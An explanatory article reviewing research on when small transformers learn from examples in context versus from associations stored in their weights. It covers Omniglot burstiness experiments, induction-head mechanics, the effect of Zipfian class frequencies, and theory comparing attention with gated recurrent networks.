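# In-context learning versus in-weights learning in transformers

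## What are in-context and in-weights learning, and how can they be told apart?

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict an item in a sequence from the items before it. A transformer's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. In-context learning (ICL) means using examples in the current input to solve a task, without changing the weights. For example, a model given a short list of invented words and their meanings must use the list to say what one of them means. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training stored in the weights, as when a model is asked for the capital of France.

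A transformer can solve many tasks with either ICL or in-weights learning. Training determines whether it uses one or a mixture of both, and this matters because only ICL generalizes to items that were not in its training data. Researchers have studied this mostly in very small transformers on artificial tasks, where they control every property of the data.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, while in most experiments on ICL and IWL it is a picture or a label. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position a "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds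 its output back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

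Attention does most of the work in ICL. An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. At each position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query vector with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones, and softmax converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then sums the value vectors in those proportions and writes the sum into the stream. Keys and queries therefore settle where a head attends, while values settle what it copies. (The query vector inside a head is a different thing from *the query* of a sequence, which is the last item, the one whose label the model must give.)

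Training starts from random weights. For each sequence, the model assigns a probability p to the correct answer, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p. A model that splits its probability evenly between two labels has a loss of 0.69, and one that splits it evenly among 1,600 labels has a loss of about 7.4. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss depends only on p, two models that compute the same probabilities by different methods have the same loss, so a falling loss curve cannot show which method a model uses.

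### Emergent learning and meta-training

"In-context learning" has two meanings in the literature. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure it as the drop in a language model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, a general gain from more context. The other meaning is few-shot learning, in which the model learns a specific task from a few worked examples. Research on competition between in-context and in-weights learning mostly uses the few-shot sense.

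Few-shot learning is older than large language models. Researchers used to produce it through meta-training, in which they reshuffle the labels for every training sequence. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer this way on 50 kinds of handwritten character and five labels. Any character could have any label, so an association stored from one sequence was useless in the next, and the model could find the answer only in the context.

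Language models train on text in which word meanings are not shuffled, yet OpenAI's GPT-3 proved to be a capable few-shot learner in 2020. This kind of ICL is called emergent because training neither requires it nor aims at it. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary text falls between the two regimes. Words recur with fairly stable meanings, which rewards storing those meanings in the weights. But a rare word tends to appear several times in one passage and then disappear, which makes the passage a little like a meta-training sequence.

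### A task with two solutions

To study emergent ICL in a controlled setting, Chan and colleagues built a task that a model could solve by either in-context or in-weights learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of its 1,623 characters is a class, with 20 exemplars drawn by 20 different people. Each 17-token sequence contains eight image-label pairs, which form the context, followed by a query image. Labels are integers, and each class keeps the same label throughout training.

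Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use letters to stand for characters when they illustrate the format. In that notation a typical training sequence looks like this:

Y 24, X 23, A 0, X 23, Y 24, X 23, B 1, Y 24, X ?

A model can get the answer, 23, in two ways. It can compare the final drawing with the eight in the context, find the same character in the second, fourth and sixth pairs, and copy the label that follows it. Or it can ignore the context, because X has had the label 23 throughout training. If both methods give 23 the same probability, the loss is the same.

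The design makes two shortcuts ineffective. The query's class appears three times in the context, which reproduces burstiness, the tendency of an item to recur within one sequence while being rare overall. If X were the only repeated character, a model could succeed by always giving the most common label. A second character, here Y, therefore also appears three times, so that strategy is right only half the time. Memorizing whole sequences wouldn't work either. With 1,600 training classes and 20 drawings of each, Singh and colleagues estimate about 1.9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences, and their longest runs, 50 million steps of 32 sequences, cover 1.6 billion.

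The task also works without drawings. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used points from random clusters that each have a fixed label. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reuses that design on networks without attention. The task also works with fewer than eight pairs. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, cut the context to two pairs and the transformer to two attention layers without MLPs, which makes the network much easier to analyze. The model of Chan and colleagues is larger but still tiny, at about 830,000 weights.

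### Four tests

Training sequences cannot distinguish the strategies, so the experimenters pause training at intervals and test the model on sequences where the strategies give different answers. Besides ICL and IWL, the tests must detect a hybrid that Singh and colleagues identified in 2025 and named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). A model using CIWL chooses among the labels in the context, but it uses stored associations to choose. In the table below, the stored labels are 23 for X, 24 for Y, 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the sequences are in the short two-pair form.

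| Sequence | Example | ICL gives | IWL gives | CIWL gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24, X ? | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 23 | a guess (23 is absent) |
| IWL test | A 0, C 2, X ? | a guess (X is absent) | 23 | a guess (23 is absent) |
| CIWL test | B 23, Y 24, X ? | a guess (X is absent) | 23 | 23 |
| Flip test | X 24, Y 23, X ? | 24 | 23 | 23 |

In the full-length ICL test, the context holds four drawings of each of two characters, and the experimenters randomly assign the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in every sequence. They compare only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. A stored association doesn't help, because it links a character to some third label. Chan and colleagues also withheld the test characters from training, so the model has no stored associations for them. A score well above 1/2 on these characters means that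 the model gets the pairing from the context.

The IWL test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context. The model chooses among all labels, so chance accuracy is about 1/1,600. Copying a label from the context always fails because the right one is not there, so even a modest score is good evidence that the model has stored class-label associations in its weights.

The CIWL test differs from the IWL test only in that the correct label appears in the context, attached to the wrong item. In the two-pair version, the experimenters score the model only on the two labels in the context, so chance is 1/2. A model that has fully stored the associations passes both tests. A model that passes the CIWL test but fails the IWL test can pick an item's label from the two in the context but cannot produce it when the context doesn't contain it.

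In the flip test, the two characters in the context have swapped labels. Unlike in the ICL test, ICL and stored associations each lead to a specific label, and both labels are available. The label given by the context counts as correct, so a score of 1 means the model always follows the context and 0 means it always follows its training. The flip test is the best guide to which strategy prevails in a model that has some of both.

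### What the tests can miss

The most serious weakness of all these tests is that their sequences differ from those the model trained on. In the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, the query's class was always in the context during training. The model reached 100% accuracy on training sequences, while its score on the IWL test rose very slowly. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights stored little, because a model that has never seen a context without a matching pair may fail to use what it has stored when it meets one. Chan and colleagues often mixed in training sequences with randomly drawn pairs, which closely resemble the IWL test, and scores on the test were then far higher. IWL scores from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not comparable.

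The ICL test, by contrast, is too lenient, because it scores only the labels 0 and 1 and so excludes the stored label. When Chan and colleagues let some of their models choose among all labels, accuracy fell. Those models could pick correctly between the two labels in the context, but they often preferred a label from outside it. The flip test is harsher, and models that Singh and colleagues trained on 1,600 classes for their 2023 paper never got above 0.5 on it. But the labels 0 and 1 belong to other characters in training, and the model has to override those pairings, which if anything makes the ICL test harder. Because it reuses these labels, the ICL test covers new characters but never new labels.

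A flip score near 0.5 could come from a model that has learned both strategies well and uses them in balance, or from one that has learned neither. Only the other tests can distinguish these cases.

The two kinds of learning also overlap. ICL depends on weights too, since training has to build the mechanisms that match and copy, and an answer that looks like recall may come partly from a tendency to repeat labels from the context. Neither answer to a flipped sequence is inherently wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the scores as measures of a model's bias toward one strategy, which seems right.

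### How an induction head copies a label

The best-understood mechanism for ICL is the induction head, which depends on a circuit spanning two layers. Suppose the model sees the sequence X 23, Y 24, X and must produce 23. The answer is at position 2, but before the first layer, the residual stream there contains only the embedding of 23, with no information about the X before it. A head in the first layer could match the final X to the earlier X at position 1, but it would then copy X instead of 23.

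The first layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's information forward. Position 2 then holds "23" and "X came before", and position 4 holds "24" and "Y came before". The second layer contains the induction head. At position 5, its query vector encodes X, and its key vectors encode the "came before" part of each earlier position. Position 2 matches best, so the head attends there and copies the label into the stream at position 5. The output layer turns this into a high score for 23.

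Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the circuit to three numbers in a simplified two-layer transformer. The first, α, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, β, sets how strongly the query attends to a label whose retrieved item matches, and the third, γ, scales the copied label. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the vectors of the i-th item and label, and q for the vector of the query. Once α is large, and leaving aside the attention that goes to positions other than the labels, the output is

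ŷ = γ Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β q·aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·aⱼ).

Suppose there are two pairs, and q·aᵢ is 1 for the matching item and 0 for the other. With β = 0, the head attends equally to both pairs and outputs an even blend of their labels. The correct label gets 73% of the weight with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 5, but no finite β gives it 100%.

The formula doesn't refer to any particular character or label, so the same three numbers work for items the model has never seen. For IWL, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) represents memorized associations as a matrix that maps each token's vector to its partner's vector. The output layer can apply this matrix directly to the query, without attention, but the matrix has to contain every pair. Earlier research suggests that in transformers with MLPs, the MLP layers hold much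 of this stored information.

Trained networks are more complicated than the three-number version. In the small transformer that Singh and colleagues examined in 2024, several second-layer heads became induction heads, and they used three previous-token heads in overlapping combinations. The researchers measured each head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. The strongest head could solve about 98% of sequences alone. When it was removed, the remaining heads together solved about as many.

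Olsson and colleagues define an induction head in full-size language models by two behaviors on a repeated string of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies the first criterion to Meta's Llama-3-8B. About 3% of the model's heads score 0.3 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect matching, and a few reach 0.98. These heads' contribution to a large model's ICL is harder to establish. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small attention-only models and saw ICL decline, but their evidence for large models with MLPs is mainly correlational.

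## Which training data push a transformer to learn from context?

Chan and colleagues suspected that in-context learning (ICL) depends on training data as well as architecture. ICL had become prominent in language models as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, so the new architecture looked like the cause. The team trained a transformer with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 64-dimensional embeddings on Omniglot sequences for 500,000 steps. They changed one property of the data at a time, with three to five runs per condition. These properties are common in text but unusual in the balanced datasets researchers use to train image classifiers. Every property affected ICL, and in the experiments that measured both ICL and in-weights learning, changes that raised one lowered the other.

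### Bursts

The basic experiment mixes bursty sequences, in which the query's class and a distractor class each appear three times in the context, with non-bursty ones, in which every pair is drawn at random from the whole training set. With 1,600 classes, a random context includes the query's class in only about one in 200 sequences, so the model usually has to rely on its weights to answer a non-bursty sequence.

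As Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, scores on the ICL test rose and scores on the IWL test fell. ICL scores were only slightly higher with training characters than with unseen ones, so the models had learned a procedure that barely depends on knowing the character. Bursts seem to be necessary in this set-up. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs, and no architecture learned from context when every sequence was non-bursty.

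This is odd if one considers only which solution fits the data best. When 90% of the sequences are bursty, a model that has memorized every label gets every training sequence right, while a model that uses only the context has to guess on nearly all of the other 10%. Yet the transformer still tends to use the context. Bursts don't make memorizing less accurate, but they give the model a second way to find the right label in most of the sequences it sees.

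Musat and colleagues calculated how strongly bursts push a two-layer transformer without MLPs toward ICL. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient that builds the induction head is b times as strong as when it appears once, because each copy contributes the same signal and the unrelated pairs contribute nothing on average. The proof assumes that b is small compared with the number of pairs in the context. In the Omniglot sequences, b is three and the context has eight pairs, so the result is only a rough guide there.

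### The number of classes

Chan and colleagues increased the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600 while keeping 90% of sequences bursty. ICL improved and IWL got worse. To get more classes than Omniglot offers, they rotated each character by quarter turns and mirrored it, which gave 12,800 classes. Both trends continued. This second increase is not a clean test of the number of classes, because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection. Those characters had several labels in the larger dataset, which also favors ICL.

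More classes should hurt IWL in particular because the weights have to hold one association per class, whereas comparing the query with eight drawings in the context is the same task however many classes there are. Each class also becomes rarer, since a given character is the query in one sequence out of 100 with 100 classes, but in one out of 12,800 with 12,800 classes.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Chan and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of exposures per class, the model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to reach a similar IWL score. They do not explain the remaining difference. A plausible explanation is that a model that already answers from the context has almost no loss left on bursty sequences, so seeing a character in one of them changes its weights very little. A model with 100 classes relies on the context less, so it would learn something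 from nearly every exposure.

The interference can also run the other way. Musat and colleagues asked what happens to the induction head if the weights store the common associations first. They divide the data into rare words, which the model never meets twice, and common words, which usually come with the same partner. Let f_r be the share of rare words, and f_v the share of cases in which a common word comes with something other than its usual partner. Once the weights hold the usual partners, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

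f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If 20% of the words are rare and common words depart from their usual associations 10% of the time, the fraction of words that require context is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. With no rare words and no exceptions, it is zero, because the stored associations are always sufficient. Dividing words into those seen constantly and those never seen twice is cruder than anything in the Omniglot data, but it captures why a small, stable set of classes is bad for ICL.

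### Changing labels and varied drawings

In the next experiment, Chan and colleagues gave each class several possible labels and, for every sequence, picked one at random to use throughout. A character could be labeled 23 in one sequence and 51 in the next, but three copies of "X 23" in the context still determined the correct label. ICL was stronger when each class had more labels.

If a character has two equally likely labels, a model that answers from its weights is right at most half the time, and its average loss on that character cannot fall below 0.69. A model that reads the label from the context can reach zero loss on a bursty sequence. Giving each character more possible labels makes the task more like meta-training.

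ICL tended to rise with within-class variation, while IWL fell. This surprised the team, since more variation makes a character harder to recognize and might be expected to hurt both kinds of learning. In the easiest condition, each class was a single image, identical every time. Intermediate conditions added fresh random noise to the pixels at each presentation. In the hardest condition, each class had its full set of Omniglot drawings.

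Extra variation probably favors learning from context because it makes both solutions harder, but answering from the weights much more so. To answer from the weights, a model must assign an unfamiliar drawing to one of 1,600 classes, while to answer from the context it only has to decide which of a few drawings looks most like the query. The benefit has a limit, because the full Omniglot drawings are so much harder to recognize than the noisy copies that the difficulty holds the scores down.

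In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) made the in-weights task harder by adding classes and swapping some of the labels. They concluded that a model is more likely to learn from context when memorization is difficult. Reddy reproduced the main effects of training data in a much smaller network.

### Does it have to be a transformer?

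Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its hidden state, instead of a record of every earlier item. They tested a plain recurrent network (RNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gates control what the summary keeps. They used the same data, with 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences. They tested each architecture with 2 and 12 layers, running each version 15 times with different learning rates.

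None of the recurrent networks scored above chance on the ICL test. They were no better than transformers at IWL either, so a stronger tendency to memorize cannot explain the failure. The networks were only roughly matched in size, with about 628,000 weights in the 12-layer LSTM and about 831,000 in the 12-layer transformer, but this difference is unlikely to have decided the result.

Lee and colleagues found that recurrent networks can sometimes learn from context. On average, their recurrent networks also memorized and ignored the context. But in the best run of each type, ICL emerged when 90% or all of the sequences were bursty, and in a third recurrent design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), it emerged with only half. With mostly bursty data, the best GRU scored about 0.87 on a test where chance is 0.5, the best LSTM about 0.7 and the best plain RNN only about 0.6, compared with roughly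 0.95 for transformers. Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky settings. RetNet, a newer design that replaces standard attention with a recurrent variant, succeeded in just two of 108 runs. At that rate, 15 runs would all fail about three times out of four, so the 2022 experiment could easily have missed an occasional success.

Some of the newer architectures differed from each other just as much. A transformer built like Meta's Llama 2 favored ICL when half the sequences were bursty, while one built like OpenAI's GPT-2 needed 90%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the way Llama 2 encodes positions explains the difference. Mamba, a leading state space model (SSM), a modern relative of recurrent networks, also learned from context reliably at 90%.

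When Lee and colleagues trained the same 13 architectures on tasks that only ICL can solve, all of them succeeded on the easiest versions, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the failures. The architectures differ in which solution training finds when both in-context and in-weights solutions are available. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism for this difference. Many SSMs have a gate that makes the trace of each item fade as later items arrive. Let α be the fraction of the matching item's signal that is left when the query arrives. A strong gate makes α small, so the network can learn little from the context, while the query arrives at full strength and is easy to associate with a stored label.

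Their simplified model has P items with fixed labels, and each label in the context is flipped with probability ε. The correct answer is the label in the context, flipped or not. At the start of training, retrieval from the context grows faster than memorization only if α is above a threshold:

α* ≈ √((1 − 2ε) / P)

With 100 items and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, and with 1,600 items it is about 0.02. More items and less reliable labels both lower the threshold. The same two data properties favor ICL in Chan's transformers, although the formula describes a quite different network. A network that starts below the threshold still learns to use the context eventually, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1/α, and α shrinks exponentially with the distance between the item and the query. In one experiment, on lists of up to 512 pairs, memorization alone gave 43% accuracy, and the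 networks with the strongest gates never exceeded that during training.

In the synthetic tasks, networks with weak gates did worse on contexts longer than those in training, because irrelevant items accumulated in the hidden state. The theory also covers only one simplified layer, and it cannot explain why the plain RNN in the 2022 experiment failed, because that network has no gate. But weakening the gates has also helped outside synthetic tasks. Tong and colleagues weakened the gates of Mamba models with 1.5 billion weights before fine-tuning them to call software tools, and the models then made up tools less often.

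Attention has an advantage when a model must find an item by its content, as it must when matching a drawing. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove that for a regression task of this kind, a state-space model must be exponentially wider than softmax attention for its errors to grow as slowly. The proof concerns what the networks can represent and doesn't establish what training would find.

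Networks without attention or recurrence can also learn from context. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, plain MLPs solved a bursty classification task with 2,048 clusters and eight context points about as well as transformers given the same amount of computation. They also moved from IWL to ICL as the number of clusters grew, so this effect does not require attention, though the MLPs needed somewhat more clusters than transformers did. In regression, the MLPs failed completely with more than 26 examples in the context. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, MLPs can reach the best possible error rate for in-context classification.

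Even among transformers, the balance depends on whether the layers are separate from the start, reused or copied. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) used the Omniglot task with only bursty sequences to compare a standard 12-layer transformer with one that applies the same four layers three times and one that starts with four layers and grows to 12 by copying them. Both alternatives kept more ICL and stored less in the weights than the standard model. The grown model scored close to an ordinary four-layer transformer on both measures, so part of the apparent effect of copying may come from starting with fewer layers. The balance that Chan and colleagues found therefore depends partly on their choice of 12 layers.

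### How well do the bursts imitate text?

Ordinary text has all of these properties. A report on a trial may repeat the defendant's surname 40 times, while thousands of other documents never mention it. A language model gains little by storing facts about such a name and a lot by looking back at earlier parts of the report. Word associations also shift between documents. Musat and colleagues give the example of "Alan", which usually comes before "Turing" in a computer science book but may come before "Baker" in a text on number theory. Within one document a word tends to keep one meaning, which is why Chan and colleagues kept each label constant within a sequence.

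A burst of three drawings by different people differs from a repeated word, which is usually exactly the same token each time. Bratulić and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting exact copies of the query image in the context. On Omniglot, a single exact copy was enough to produce ICL, and copies gave stronger and steadier ICL than bursts of different drawings. On three collections of photographs (CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and the texture set DTD), bursts alone produced no ICL, but exact copies produced it on all three. Photographs are harder to match than drawings, and these datasets also have far fewer classes. CIFAR-100 has 100, of which 20 were reserved for testing, so we would expect weak ICL there from the class-count result. Copies produced ICL despite this, which suggests that they have a strong effect.

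This is consistent with the finding that variation within a class helps in-context learning, because the two experiments vary different things. Exact copies make it trivial to match the query with its context, while the same class still appears as different images in other sequences, which keeps memorization hard. In the easiest condition of Chan and colleagues, every image of a class was identical everywhere. This made both matching and memorization easy, and IWL benefited more.

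Texts can also be related to different degrees, whereas a class in these experiments is either in the context or absent. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on a single real language task, with contexts that varied in their similarity to the target. Similarity mattered, and so did contrast among the context examples, which makes the difference between learning from the examples and copying their labels indiscriminately. The distractor class in the Omniglot sequences provides a crude form of this contrast.

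Another difference is that the model in the 2022 experiments predicts only the final label, while a language model predicts every token. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues did also imitate the uneven word frequencies of text, where a few words make up much of any page and most words hardly ever appear.

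## Can one model do both, and what do skewed class frequencies have to do with it?

In the experiments so far, no model stayed good at both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), although language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that class frequencies explain the difference, because their earlier experiments used every character equally often.

### How skewed is a Zipfian distribution?

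A Zipfian distribution ranks the classes from the commonest (rank 1) to the rarest and gives the class of rank r the probability

p(r) = r^(−α) / Σₛ s^(−α)

where the sum runs over all ranks. The Zipf exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all classes are equally common. At α = 1 the tenth class is a tenth as common as the first, and at α = 2 it is a hundredth as common.

At α = 1, the sum over the 12,800 classes of the enlarged Omniglot set is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,800, or about 10.03. The most common class therefore accounts for about 10% of the draws, and the ten most common account for 2.93/10.03, or 29%. With equal frequencies, every class would account for 1/12,800 of the draws. Classes ranked beyond 12,800/10.03, or about 1,275, are rarer than that, and they make up nine-tenths of the set.

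| Zipf exponent | Commonest class | Ten commonest classes | Rarest 90% of classes, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 0.00003% |

Of these four exponents, only 1 gives a sizable share of the draws both to a handful of classes and to the long tail.

### Both abilities in one model

Chan and colleagues trained their 12-layer transformer on these 12,800 classes with exponents from 0 to 3, keeping 90% of the sequences bursty. They ran each condition three times and averaged accuracy over steps 400,000 to 500,000. On the IWL test, they scored the ten most common classes separately from the others.

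With no skew, the model learned from context and stored almost nothing in its weights. As the exponent rose, ICL declined and IWL of the common classes improved. Both were high at an exponent of around 1. At an exponent of 3, IWL got worse even for the common classes, because the top three made up 97% of the data and left very little for the other seven.

The model never memorized the rare classes and scored at chance on them at every exponent. It therefore does both kinds of learning, but for different characters. Its weights hold the labels of a few common characters, and it can read the labels of unfamiliar characters from the context.

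The coexistence is also weaker than the headline scores suggest, because the exponent-1 models often chose a label from outside the context when all labels were available.

The result may not explain language models. English word frequencies also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may depend on the training regime.

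Later results support the warning. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar 12-layer transformer for 100,000 steps. ICL accuracy, where chance is 50%, was 73% at exponent 0, 84% at exponent 1 and 50% at exponent 2. IWL accuracy was 4%, 65% and 98%. Exponent 1 again gave both abilities, but ICL was sensitive to the network's size. It fell to chance at exponent 1 when they used four layers instead of 12, made the network that encodes the images four times as wide, or widened the transformer from 64 to 72 dimensions. They don't report the spread across runs, so some of these differences may be luck. Exponent 1 also failed to give both abilities when they replaced the drawings with clusters of word vectors from Meta's Llama models. The standard transformer then scored 97% to 99% on IWL but stayed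 at chance on ICL.

### Two predictors and a gate

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer a theory of why skew allows coexistence. (The 2022 experiments were the work of a different Chan, Stephanie.) Their simplified model has two predictors. The in-weight predictor g looks only at the query x and works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for every item. The in-context predictor h outputs a blend of the labels in the context, with more weight on labels whose items resemble the query, as a simple induction head would. For an input x̃, which consists of a context and a query, the model outputs

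f(x̃) = λ(x̃) g(x) + (1 − λ(x̃)) h(x̃)

The gate λ lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by input. Ideally it is 1 for inputs where g has the lower expected error on new data, and 0 elsewhere.

The error of g depends on N, the number of times x has been the query in training. Bryan Chan and colleagues use a standard estimator that gives label i the probability (Nᵢ + 1/2) / (N + C/2), where Nᵢ counts how often x came with label i and C is the number of possible labels. Its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most roughly

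((C − 1)/2) · ln(N)/N

The lowest achievable loss is zero if x always has the same label. In that case, with ten possible labels, the estimator's loss is 2.30 before x first appears, 0.36 after 10 appearances, 0.04 after 100 and 0.004 after 1,000. The factor C − 1 means that each appearance helps less when there are more possible labels. This may partly explain why the 2022 models with 1,600 classes memorized more slowly than those with 100, even after the same number of exposures per class.

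The error of h doesn't depend on N. It depends on how many of the L labels in the context are wrong. If k are wrong, the loss lies between

k(1 − εC) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

and

−ln((1 − εC)(L − k)/L + ε)

Here h assigns every label at least a small probability ε, and B limits how much extra weight h can give to items that resemble the query. If h weights all pairs equally, its loss equals the upper bound. If no label in the context is correct, the loss is ln(1/ε).

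Bryan Chan and colleagues illustrate the bounds with L = 8, C = 10, ε = 0.001 and B = 1. A bursty Omniglot sequence has three right labels out of eight, so k = 5 and the loss of h is between 0.19 and 0.99. For an item with a fixed label, a lookup table reaches a lower loss than h after the item has appeared somewhere between 3 and 21 times. If all eight labels are right, the loss of h is only 0.009, and the table needs about 500 appearances to get below it. If none is right, the loss of h is 6.9, which is worse than guessing, so the table has a lower loss from the start.

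Label noise can favor either memorizing labels or copying them from the context. Suppose an item has its usual label 90% of the time and a second label the other 10%, and the context contains one example of it. If the example's label and the query's label vary independently, memorizing the usual label is wrong 10% of the time, while copying from the context is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If the example and the query always share a label, copying is never wrong, while memorizing is still wrong 10% of the time. The second case resembles an experiment by Stephanie Chan's team, which gave each class several labels but used only one of them within a sequence. This strengthened in-context learning.

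The claim that g eventually overtakes h may not hold if the context always contains the answer and attention can become very sharp. With B = 1, a matching item can get at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an unrelated one, so wrong labels always cause some error. As B grows, the lower bound shrinks toward ε(C − 1), which is close to zero, and the two predictors may tie. Bryan Chan and colleagues say that their theory leaves this case open. The theory is better supported when some sequences offer no useful context, as at the start of a document.

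During training, each example is new when the model predicts it, so its loss is a fair substitute for the error on new data, which the gate has no access to. For each input, the gate can keep a running total of both predictors' losses and move toward the predictor with the lower total. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that with a suitable learning rule, the gate's excess loss over N examples grows no faster than √(KN), where K is the number of distinct inputs. The average excess then shrinks to zero, provided that inputs recur. In the Omniglot task almost every sequence is new, so K is close to N and the bound guarantees nothing. A real network would need a gate that generalizes from one sequence to similar ones.

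### Why skew lets both survive

Suppose the lookup table needs n appearances of an item before it outweighs the context. After N training sequences with a Zipf exponent of 1, the class of rank r has been the query about N/(10r) times, so only classes down to rank N/(10n) have appeared often enough. The model should therefore answer from its weights for common classes and from the context for rare ones, and the boundary should move to rarer classes as training continues.

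With equal frequencies there is no such boundary, because all 12,800 classes pass the threshold at about the same time. The model should therefore go from using the context for every class to using its weights for every class, with only a short overlap.

At exponent 2, ICL disappeared in both experiments, although the theory predicts that it should thrive because the boundary moves more slowly and most classes stay on the context side for a very long time. This is probably because the theory leaves out how hard it is to learn h. The gate can only select copying if training has built a mechanism that copies, and at exponent 2 the rarest 90% of classes supply only about one query in 2,300. Musat and colleagues' formula for how stored associations slow the formation of the induction head gives a similar result. If the weights already store the most common tenth of the classes, the gradient that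 builds the head falls to about 23% of its original size at exponent 1 and to 0.04% at exponent 2.

On this account, skew only delays the end of ICL, because with enough training even the rarest class passes the threshold. It would take much longer training runs to find out how long ICL and in-weights learning overlap in practice.

### How well do transformers match the theory?

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Five common classes made up 90% of the draws, and five rare classes made up the rest. Each item was a noisy copy of its class's vector. The context held a single pair, which came from the query's class 90% of the time. They varied the number of training examples from 64 to about a million. To test for ICL, they shifted the labels among the common classes and among the rare ones, which works like the flip test.

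They also trained two reference transformers, one on sequences whose context always contained the query's class and one on sequences whose context never did. They used the errors of these two networks as proxies for the errors of h and g.

The results mostly followed the theory:

- ICL appeared with few training examples and faded with many, and it faded sooner for common classes. In between, the transformer used its weights for common classes and the context for rare ones.
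- With 95 rare classes instead of five, ICL survived to larger training sets before fading.
- With twice as much noise in the items, memorization never caught up and ICL did not fade.
- When the context had four pairs and only one was relevant, ICL never appeared.

The same pattern held with a GRU in place of the transformer. When the gated model itself was trained, its gate moved toward g as g became more accurate. On Omniglot, with 20 common and 1,603 rare classes, the transformer learned from context only for the rare classes and then lost that ability. Each rare class came up about 200 times in 100,000 steps, while each common class came up that often within the first 200 steps. A language model showed a similar loss of ICL when it was made to memorize a few facts.

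The theory predicts that the transformer should have kept its ICL when the Omniglot images had very strong noise, because the reference network for memorization never became more accurate than the one for ICL. Yet the transformer lost its ICL as the training set grew. The reference networks are also unreliable. In some conditions, the network that always had a useful context memorized anyway, so its error no longer measured what ICL could achieve.

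### Are the two predictors really separate?

In the theory, g and h share nothing, so improving g doesn't make h any worse. The gate just stops using h where g is better. On items the model has never seen, g can do no better than chance, so the theory predicts that the model will rely on the context, however well it has memorized everything else.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report experiments that contradict this. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict every token in invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each document described three people twice, in different words, and 1% of the facts in the first descriptions were wrong. They then asked the model about people who never appeared in training, with the answer in the prompt. When everyone was equally common in the training data, the model learned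 to use the prompt early on but had largely lost the skill by the end of training, when its accuracy was 31.5%. When people's frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, its final accuracy was 84.0%.

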